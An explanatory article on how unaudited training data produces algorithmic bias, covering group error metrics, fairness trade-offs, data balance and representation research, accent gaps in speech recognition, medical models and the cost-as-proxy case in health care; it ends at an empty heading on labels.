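# How unaudited training data leads to algorithmic bias, and which audits catch it

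## What is a training-data audit, and what can go wrong without one?

A training-data audit is a systematic check of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. The auditor looks at where the examples came from, whom they cover, and how accurate they are for each group of people who share a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Companies build these models to sort job applications, score borrowers, match faces and estimate medical need. Algorithmic bias usually means that a model's mistakes or refusals fall more heavily on one group without good reason.

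In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law-review article on data mining and American discrimination law, Barocas and Selbst (2016) gave an early account of how training data leads to algorithmic bias. They argued that imperfect data lets an algorithm inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. The resulting discrimination is almost always unintentional, which makes its source unusually hard to find or to explain to a court. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) thought "biased data" too vague a diagnosis and traced harm to seven points between collecting records and using the finished system.

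### From past records to a decision about a person

Suresh and Guttag explain the process with an imaginary lender that collects records of past customers. Each record holds features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label, which is the recorded answer the model should learn to give. In this case, the label is whether the customer repaid. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible across the records as a whole. Training includes no independent check on who is creditworthy, so if a branch manager once marked good customers as bad risks, those marks are treated as correct answers.

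A model's target is the quantity it predicts, which may differ from what the lender cares about. The lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay the next loan, but the records show whether borrowers repaid earlier ones. They contain no repayment data for people the lender turned away.

A model can do well on familiar records by memorising them, so developers hold some back. With 1,000 records, the imaginary lender might train on 600, use 100 to choose between candidate models, and leave 300 untouched until the end as a test set. The model's score on the test set estimates how well it will do on new applicants, provided they resemble the people in the records. But the test set comes from the same records as the training data, so it has the same gaps and wrong labels. If the model has learned to repeat the branch manager's errors, the test will count them as correct answers.

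The finished model typically gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The lender chooses a threshold, say 0.7, and approves applicants who score above it. This is a business decision about how much risk to accept, and moving the threshold changes who gets a loan even if the model stays the same.

### Counting errors and approvals by group

As an invented example, suppose 200 people apply for loans, half from group A and half from group B, and we know in advance who would repay.

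| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 32 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 18 |
| Would not repay, approved | 12 | 8 |
| Would not repay, refused | 28 | 42 |
| False negative rate | 12 of 60 = 20% | 18 of 50 = 36% |
| False positive rate | 12 of 40 = 30% | 8 of 50 = 16% |
| Selection rate | 60 of 100 = 60% | 40 of 100 = 40% |

"Positive" here means "would repay". The false negative rate is the percentage of people who would repay that the bank refuses. The false positive rate is the percentage of people who would not repay that the bank approves. The selection rate is the percentage of a whole group that the bank approves, whether or not they would repay. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. For group B, it is 40/60, or 0.67.

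American hiring guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a test known as the "four-fifths rule". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, voted to rescind the rule on 8 December 2026, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The ratio is still useful for comparing groups in both lending and hiring.

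Groups can have unequal selection rates without unequal error rates, and vice versa. Suppose 100 people from each group apply to a bank for a loan, and 60 in group A and 50 in group B deserve approval. A model that made no errors would approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B, so its selection rates would be unequal. Now suppose the bank approves 50 people from each group, choosing only deserving applicants in group A but drawing lots in group B. The impact ratio, which compares the groups' selection rates, is 1, but the bank rejects about half of the deserving applicants in group B and only 10 of the 60 in group A.

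Lenders can see whether approved customers repay, but they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so a false negative rate in lending always depends on an estimate. Selection rates are much easier to compute because they require only the decisions and each applicant's group.

### Three checks a company can omit

A company can fail to examine the data, fail to test the model group by group, or refuse to let outsiders look.

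Examining the data means checking its coverage, labels and variables before training. Two invented cases from Suresh and Guttag show why the cause of a bias matters. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that it was trained on too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds more of their records, and the model improves. A colleague's hiring model rates women as unsuitable far more often than men. He also adds many more women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings that people gave to candidates and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones. The two problems look alike in the models' output, so telling them apart requires examining the records and how people made them.

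Testing by group, or disaggregated evaluation, means reporting errors separately for each group and, where the sample is large enough, for each subgroup, such as Black women. In the loan table, the model is right for 76% of group A and 74% of group B. Those accuracy figures look similar, but the bank refuses deserving applicants from group B almost twice as often. Averages also hid a disparity in the face-search software on Britain's Police National Database, where false matches were much more common for some ethnic groups.

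Group tests can miss problems with the labels because they compare predictions with those same labels. For example, an American health algorithm used the cost of care to stand in for illness, and a test against recorded costs could not reveal what was wrong with using costs this way. So a company that tests by group still needs to examine the data.

An outside audit is an examination by people who neither built nor sell the system, with or without the company's help. Insiders choose which groups to compare, which errors to count and which data to test on, and each choice can make the product look better than it is, even if no one intends it. Suresh and Guttag recommend making such choices with specialists in the field and the people the system affects. They also offer their list of sources of harm as a guide for regulators and others who want to question a system from outside.

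### What the omission causes

Skipping an audit lets an existing fault in the training data reach deployment and keep affecting decisions about real people, though it rarely creates the fault. The omission matters only if there is a fault, the audit would have found it, and someone with the authority to delay or change the system would have acted on the result.

Most of the seven sources of bias that Suresh and Guttag describe are in place before final testing begins. Historical bias comes from accurate records of an unequal world. Representation bias comes from records that contain too little data about some people, and measurement bias comes from variables or labels that are poor proxies for what they are meant to measure, especially when they are worse proxies for one group. Model-building can add aggregation bias, where one model serves groups that need different ones, and learning bias,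 where the training goal widens existing gaps. Evaluation bias arises when unrepresentative test data or crude metrics hide failures. Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something it was not built to do, as when a court uses a reoffending risk score to set sentence length. Checking only the training data would miss several of these.

Commercial face-analysis programs are a fairly good example of how unaudited training data leads to bias. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that these programs did much worse on dark-skinned women. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag judged that too little training data for this group had "likely" caused the failure. The benchmarks, shared image collections that developers use to compare programs, had not exposed the failure because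 they included few dark-skinned women: 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark and 4.4% in another. After the outside test, other developers began to measure their programs on more balanced collections.

Poor testing sometimes helps produce the bias. Developers pick the candidate model with the best benchmark score, so if the benchmark includes few members of some group, a model that performs poorly for that group can still be chosen. Decisions also affect later records. If managers watch the workers at one factory more closely than the rest, they will log more mistakes there, and the log will then seem to justify watching those workers even more closely. An early audit is more useful than a late one in such a loop, because each round adds more records with the same fault.

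### Disparate impact, and when a disparity is unlawful

American law distinguishes treating someone worse because of race or sex from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule burdens one group more than others. Disparate impact is a constant concern with algorithms because a model can sort people by group without any record of their group. Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that accurate decisions often require factors that correlate with protected traits, and that there is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be to be a concern.

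The traditional legal approach is to require a justification. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how a claim has proceeded under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. First, the worker shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer may then answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. An impact ratio of 0.67 therefore helps with the first step, but it doesn't establish whether the policy serves a legitimate purpose or whether a less discriminatory alternative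 exists.

The law also varies by product and has been changing. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that a federal rule effective 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact, from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Fair Housing Act and some state laws still recognise disparate impact, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Under the new rule, the invented loan table could support a federal disparate-impact claim if the loans were mortgages but not if they were credit cards. In employment, the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 opinion that liability should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An auditor has reason to report the disparity whether or not a court would act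 on it, because the 18 deserving applicants in group B are still without a loan.

### Why the measures conflict

In general, an auditor cannot demand equality on every measure at once, because the measures are mathematically incompatible. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that about the same share of high-scoring defendants in both groups went on to reoffend, so a high-risk score meant the same thing for each group.

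Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, using ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are truly positive. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people marked positive who really are. With FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, it is always the case that

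FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The loan table fits this equation. In both groups 80% of approved applicants repay, so PPV is 0.8 and an approval predicts repayment equally well. Group A's base rate is 60%, so its false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 30%. Group B's base rate is 50%, so its false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.64, or 16%.

Suppose that better data lets the bank approve 50 people in group B, of whom 40 repay. Group B's false negative rate falls to 20%, equal to group A's, while its PPV stays at 80% and the impact ratio rises to 0.83. But the false positive rate is now 20% in group B and 30% in group A. Because the groups' base rates differ, no adjustment can close that gap while keeping both the false negative rates and the PPVs equal. In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants,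 so COMPAS could not have met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores, with no threshold involved. It considers three conditions: a score of, say, 0.7 means a 70% chance in each group, truly positive people have the same average score in each group, and truly negative people do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those special cases nearly does. The theorem also covers human judges, so replacing the program with a person doesn't remove the conflict between the conditions.

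The auditor therefore has to choose, and the choice depends on how a mistake harms the person affected. In lending, where "positive" means "will repay", a false negative harms the applicant and a false positive harms the lender. In criminal justice, "positive" means "will reoffend", so a false positive can deprive someone of their liberty. However, Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are used to direct people towards support, in which case a high score may benefit them.

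Base rates need the same scrutiny as any other figure in the data. The COMPAS outcomes count people the police rearrested, and Suresh and Guttag warn that arrests measure crime differently where policing is heavier. Some of the gap between the 51% and 39% base rates may therefore come from policing rather than behaviour. The equation holds even when the rates are mismeasured.

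## Why does a model make more mistakes on people missing from its data?

Training lowers a model's average error, and a group with few records has little weight in that average. The model can therefore make many mistakes on the group with almost no effect on its overall score. Having few records also makes what the model learns about the group less reliable. Collecting more data often helps, but how much depends on the cause of the mistakes and the source of the new records.

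### How minimising average error favours the majority

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write a model's error across a population as a weighted average of its errors on each group. With two groups,

overall error = (A's share × A's error) + (B's share × B's error)

The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the lowest average error on the training records, so each group's error counts in proportion to its share of those records. If group B supplies 1% of the records and group A the rest, cutting B's error by ten percentage points lowers the average only about as much as cutting A's by a tenth of a point.

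Suppose a lender has 9,900 records from group A and 100 from group B. It approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off, which the training program chooses. People in group A repay if they earn more than £30,000. People in group B, who have lower living costs, repay if they earn more than £20,000. Incomes in both groups are spread evenly from £10,000 to £60,000, so each £1,000 band contains 198 people from A and two from B.

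A cut-off of £30,000 produces no mistakes in group A, but it wrongly refuses the 20 people in group B who earn between £20,000 and £30,000. Lowering it to £29,000 would correct two of those refusals but approve 198 people in group A who will not repay. Total mistakes would rise from 20 to 216, so the program keeps the cut-off at £30,000, where the model's error rate is 0.2% across all records and 20% in group B.

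Balancing the data would not solve this problem. With equal numbers from each group, every cut-off between £20,000 and £30,000 would give the same total number of mistakes, and changing the cut-off would only move mistakes from one group to the other. A more flexible model could learn a separate cut-off for each group, perhaps using a variable such as postcode, but it would have only 100 records for learning group B's.

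### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's error into noise, bias and variance, because each needs a different remedy. If we drew many random training samples of the same size and trained a model on each, the "main prediction" for an applicant would be the majority vote of these models. The "optimal prediction" is the best guess anyone could make from the recorded variables.

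Noise is the error that remains even with the optimal prediction. Two applicants may have identical records, yet one repays and the other does not, so no model can be right about both. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that occurs when the main prediction, the models' majority vote, differs from the optimal one, often because the model is too simple, like the single cut-off above. Variance is the error that occurs when individual models depart from that vote because of the particular sample each was trained on.

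For each group,

error = noise + bias + variance

and the gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance, ignoring the sign. The equation works for the overall error rate and for false positive and false negative rates. It needs one adjustment for yes-or-no predictions: where the majority vote is not the optimal prediction, a model that departs from it does better, so variance there counts as a reduction in error.

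Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) demonstrate variance in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* by training 100 models on random resamples of the COMPAS data. All 100 predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but their predictions were split for another, whose result would have depended on which model a court used. With a more complex type of model, predictions for nearly a quarter of the people in the test data were split almost evenly between the two outcomes. Predictions varied about as much for one racial group as for the other. In a census dataset for predicting income, however, they varied more for men than for women.

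More examples of the same kind mainly reduce variance. Reducing bias usually requires a more flexible model, and reducing noise requires new variables. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected error on both only if someone measures more variables or accepts avoidable mistakes.

In Chen and colleagues' analysis of census data, the model failed to identify 41% of the female executives and managers who earned over $50,000, compared with 16% of the male ones. In other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54% for women and 46% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, the remedy would be to record narrower job categories, and adding more women with the same variables would do little.

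### What extra examples do for a group

A learning curve shows how error changes with the number of training examples, *n*. Chen and colleagues use a curve of the form

error = α*n*^(−β) + δ

The first part shrinks as *n* grows. The constant δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, made up of noise and any bias.

Suppose the curve for both groups is error = 0.05 + *n*^(−0.5).

| | Examples | Error |
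|---|---|---|
| Group A now | 9,900 | 6.0% |
| Group A with 900 more | 10,800 | 5.96% |
| Group B now | 100 | 15.0% |
| Group B with 900 more | 1,000 | 8.2% |

Adding 900 examples from group B cuts that group's error by almost seven percentage points, while adding 900 from group A cuts group A's error by about 0.04. Even a company that cared only about its overall error would do better to collect the examples from group B. If B makes up 1% of its customers, overall error falls from 6.09% to 6.03% with the examples from B, and to 6.05% with those from A.

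The gains from more data soon diminish. Group B would need about 10,000 examples to match group A's 6% error rate, and no amount of data would take either group below 5%. If B's error rate could not fall below 12% because the recorded variables were less informative about its members, more examples could never close the gap.

When Chen and colleagues increased the census training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40%. But they estimated that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about four percentage points in false negative rates and eight in false positive rates.

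In *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, Madden (2025) measured how the error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, changed with the amount of training data. Researchers usually score such systems by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The largest version of Whisper has a rate of about 5% on the speech it handles best, but its rate on Jamaican Patois was 89%. After extra training on Patois, a smaller version had a rate of 40% with 20 hours of recordings, 34% with 35 hours and 30% with 40 hours.

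*TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, quotes a formula fitted to Patois speech in which the error rate is proportional to the hours of recordings raised to the power −0.269. At that rate, doubling the hours of recordings cuts the error rate by about 17%, and halving the error rate takes about 13 times as many hours.

Collecting more speech of all kinds has been a less reliable remedy. Whisper was trained on more than 680,000 hours of audio, but *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that the data was heavily skewed towards a few dominant varieties of English and Mandarin. Whisper recognised Midwestern American speech as English every time, but Malaysian-accented English only 61.4% of the time.

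*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. In each dataset, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap in word error rate ranged from nine percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. The gap narrowed significantly over the years in only two datasets. For speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, a 2023 Meta system's error rate on one set of sentences was 65 points higher than an earlier OpenAI system's.

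These gaps are larger than they would be for a typical accent because they are measured on the worst-served one. The systems also differ in design and purpose, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training data. Still, it gives little reason to expect that larger models and datasets alone will close the gaps.

### Dividing a fixed number of examples

Records from one group can also help a model with another. Rolf and colleagues therefore extend the learning curve to include both a group's own records, *n*_g, and the total number of records, *n*:

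group error = σ²*n*_g^(−p) + τ²*n*^(−q) + δ

If σ is large, the group needs many records of its own. If σ is zero, anyone's records will do.

Rolf and colleagues use this formula to ask how a company should divide a fixed number of records between groups. When the groups differ only in size, overall error is lowest if each group's share of the data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(*p* + 1). This gives small groups a larger share of the data than their share of the population.

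In the invented example, *p* is 0.5 and group B makes up 1% of the population. To get the lowest average error from 10,000 records, a company should take about 446 from group B instead of the proportional 100. Group B's error then falls from 15% to 9.7%, while group A's rises by only about 0.02 percentage points. An equal split would bring both groups to 6.4% but raise the overall error by 0.3 percentage points. The company has to decide whether it wants the lowest average error or the lowest error for the worst-served group.

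Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, including skin images grouped by patients' age, book reviews grouped by genre, and income records grouped by sex. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied each group's share from 0% to 100%. In the middle of that range, overall error changed little, while the error for each group could change considerably. Developers can therefore reduce one group's error there without raising overall error much. At the extremes, overall error could rise sharply, as it did in the skin data when less than 20% of the images came from patients aged 55 or over.

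The groups also differed in how much they gained from each other's data. In the skin data, according to the fitted formula, results for older patients appeared to depend almost entirely on images of older patients, while younger patients benefited from images of both age groups. In the income data, the total number of records mattered more than the number from each sex. Rolf and colleagues caution that quite different values in the formula can fit the same results.

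A company that cannot collect more records from an underrepresented group can give more weight to the ones it has. If a group is 10% of the population but 1% of the data, each of its records can count ten times. This corrects the group's weight in the average, but the model still has to learn from the same few people, so variance can be high. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting helped most when a group's share of the data was very small, but it helped less than starting with a well-divided dataset, and it made the book-review model worse.

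They also tried using a small pilot sample to plan a larger collection. They fitted the formula to 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then chose the split that should minimise the worse genre's error. On average, this beat both an equal split and one that matched the population. But across the ten pilots, the recommended share for one genre in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%, so a company shouldn't put much trust in a single pilot.

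### When balance makes little difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested the common belief that balancing a dataset always helps. They used four datasets: handwritten digits in red or green, chest X-rays, images of skin lesions, and online comments that people had rated as toxic or harmless. For each dataset, they trained a model on a random subset, then retrained its last layer on 11 datasets of equal size, in which the share of examples from a group such as women ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

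The researchers fitted a straight line to the model's accuracy on each group as the group's share of the retraining data rose. The slope estimates how much accuracy rises when that share goes from none to all. In the three real-world datasets, slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, or from no gain to 14 percentage points. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its retraining data contained only older patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its retraining data contained none from that source.

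Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for why some groups benefit more than others from extra data: the group was scarce in the original training set, the original model did badly on it, or it had very unequal numbers of positive and negative labels. None consistently predicted which groups would benefit. For example, X-rays of patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original data, yet results for these patients did not improve as their share rose.

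One proposed explanation is that the model represents groups differently. A neural network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space, and its last layer uses those numbers to make a prediction. If X-rays of men and women with the same illness land in the same region, a rule learned from men will also work for women. Otherwise, the last layer needs examples from both.

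Alloula and colleagues measured the separation between the two groups by comparing members with the same label. They used total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In the digits dataset, the task was to tell odd numbers from even ones. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits, which were hardly separated. As expected, changing the share of red digits made almost no difference, but accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply when the retraining data contained few of them. In the real-world datasets too, accuracy on a group tended to depend more on its share of the data when the groups were further apart.

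A theorem supports part of this explanation. Suppose two models share the same internal representation, and their last layers learn from datasets that differ only in the mix of groups. If the distance between the groups is at most ε, then for either group

difference in group accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and the two models' overall accuracy differs by one percentage point, each group's accuracy can differ by at most five points between the models.

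The theorem rules out a large effect when the distance is small, but it does not guarantee that balance will matter when the distance is large. The proof covers only yes-or-no predictions, a fixed representation and a fixed test population. Developers also have to estimate ε, and small samples tend to make the estimate too large; the smallest group in the skin data had only 60 images. Alloula and colleagues describe the theorem as one instance of their hypothesis, not a proof of the whole.

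The original model in the main experiment had already learned from a random sample that included both groups, so a 0% share in the retraining data doesn't show what happens when a model has never been trained on a group. Alloula and colleagues therefore also retrained whole networks and trained new ones from scratch. Greater separation was still correlated with greater sensitivity (correlations between 0.33 and 0.93), and the effects on the error measure used in training were up to ten times larger. When they used a training penalty to reduce the separation by about 13%, the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This is tentative evidence that separation causes the sensitivity, though the original effect was tiny.

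Alloula and colleagues then tried the method on two large X-ray models, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the data by imaging procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference. They warn that companies could misuse such results to avoid collecting data on marginalised groups. Results for broad categories such as "white" and "non-white" may also not hold for the smaller groups within them.

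### Mixed results in medicine

Recent medical studies also find that the effect of balance depends on the group and the task. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, 2026) trained models to recognise skin cancer using seven different ratios of men to women, and tested them on equal numbers of each. When 95% of the training images came from men, the standard model did clearly better on men. When 95% came from women, the small proportion of men was enough for it to do about equally well on both.

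Age followed a different pattern. The models performed best on patients aged 50 or under whether the training data was balanced, favoured the young or favoured the old, even when these younger patients made up only 5% of it. That gap looks more like a difference in noise or bias than in variance, which would suggest older patients' lesions are harder to classify from these images. Raumanns and colleagues ran no formal significance tests, so small differences in their results may be due to chance.

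In eye disease, the age mix of the training data did matter. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compares two models trained on eye photographs from different populations. People under 40 made up 27.9% of one population and 1.5% of the other, while people over 70 made up 3.6% and 51.8%. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. In detecting eye damage from diabetes, the model trained on the younger population had an AUROC 0.073 higher than the other model's on young patients and 0.047 lower on old ones. The two models did about equally well on middle-aged patients.

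Models sometimes perform better on a smaller group than on the largest one. When Chen and colleagues used a model to predict deaths in intensive care, white patients made up 70.8% of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of models that write chest X-ray reports, found that the models almost always performed best for Black patients, although the data contained fewer than half as many Black patients as white patients.

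Group totals can also overstate how much a model has to learn from. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) examines 17,728 images from a widely used skin-cancer collection. The two darkest of six skin types account for 1,407 images (7.94%), but only eight images show melanoma on the second-darkest type. A model has very little to learn from about melanoma on that skin type, however many harmless moles on dark skin it is trained on. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) measured skin tone on a continuous scale and found that, across most tones, accuracy was higher where the training data had more images of similar skin.

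### When data from new sources hurts

A hospital with few patients from a particular group may have to borrow records from other hospitals. The borrowed records make the sample larger, which tends to reduce variance, but the other hospitals may treat different illnesses, record them differently or have different death rates. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between the training data and the people a model will serve "distribution shift".

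Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied this trade-off using records from 12 American intensive care units. They trained models to predict deaths at one hospital, then added patients from other hospitals to the training data. Adding one hospital's data raised AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

They had more success when they chose hospitals with similar records. They measured similarity by training a separate model to guess which hospital a record came from, and treated hospitals as more alike when the guess was harder. For one hospital, a model trained only on its own data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, despite the larger training set.

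Choosing similar hospitals did not reliably help the worst-served racial group. That group's accuracy rose from 58% to 83% at one hospital but fell from 75% to 50% at the hospital with the improved AUROC. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the fall. Only 42 of the 2,529 patients in that hospital's records were Black, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven.

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) looked more closely at racial groups in the same database. They began with 1,000 patients from one hospital and added 1,000 from another. The table gives the average percentage-point change in accuracy for the best, median and worst choice of added hospital.

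| Added hospital | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

Neither the increase in a group's share of the data nor the number of patients added from that group reliably predicted whether the model would become more accurate for that group. Predictions for a minority group sometimes got worse even when the added patients came from the original hospital.

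Outcome rates were a better guide for choosing data. If a model predicts that 20% of a group will die and only 8% do, at least 12% of its predictions must be wrong. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy for minority groups tended to rise when the added data brought the predicted rate closer to the true one, and they recommend choosing new sources on that basis. To do this, a hospital needs reliable outcome records for the group. Even then, a model can predict the right number of deaths but pick the wrong patients.

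## How can a large, balanced dataset still teach discrimination?

Even when every group has plenty of records, a model can learn to discriminate from what those records contain. The target may measure the wrong thing, or the labels may repeat past unfair decisions. Lenders and employers see outcomes only for the people they accepted. A model's predictions can also influence which records an organisation collects next, so a small error can grow.

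### A target that measures the wrong thing

Suppose a health insurer wants to offer extra care to its sickest members. It has no single measure of sickness, so it trains a model to predict next year's medical costs. Its data covers 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. In both groups, need for care is spread evenly from 0 to 20 units. Each unit of need leads to $1,000 of spending in group A but $700 in group B, whose members find it harder to get to a doctor.

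The insurer offers extra care to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. Suppose the model predicts every bill to the dollar.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need that produces a $10,000 bill | 10 units | 14.3 units |
| People offered extra care | 500 | 286 |
| False negative rate, tested against costs | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate, tested against need of 10 units or more | 0% | 43% |

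The model makes no mistakes in either group when tested against costs, so reporting its errors by group reveals nothing. The 214 people in group B who needed at least 10 units of care but didn't get the offer count as correct refusals, because their bills were below $10,000. More records from group B would only confirm that its members cost less. To find the problem, the insurer has to compare the model's scores with another measure of health, such as diagnoses or blood tests.

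In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this fault in a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

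The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they could examine the algorithm's inputs, target and predictions, and compare them with what later happened to each patient. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

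Checking the scores only against patients' costs would have missed this bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The averages were also close among the top-scoring 5%, at $35,541 and $34,059. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so being uninsured can't explain the difference. The researchers point to other likely causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

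The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many places in the programme Black patients had lost because of this. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the target. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

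| Target | Share of all costs in the top-scoring 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top-scoring 3% | Black share of the top-scoring 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, so a developer could have defended any of the targets. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

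Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new target cut the excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction, with the same patients, inputs and training method.

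Cost was an understandable choice of target, and most developers would have seen no reason to question it. The programme was partly meant to save money, insurers already had the cost data, and an actuarial review of the ten most widely used algorithms had judged them all by how well they predicted cost.

### When more information makes a model worse

A company that can't find a better target for its model to predict may get better results by using fewer inputs. Developers often give a model every variable they have, assuming the useless ones won't affect its predictions. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that an extra variable can improve predictions of the label while worsening predictions of the outcome the label stands for.

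Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But they are also more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to raise that person's score, even though their risk of committing a crime is lower.

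Among people who are alike on the other inputs, a variable may be positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the other way round. Leaving such a variable out generally improves predictions of the true outcome. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice to include more information holds. A developer can calculate the variable's correlation with the label from the training data, but usually has to make an assumption about its correlation with the true outcome, because nobody has recorded that outcome.

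Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs, using a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used 150 variables, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

### Labels that repeat old decisions

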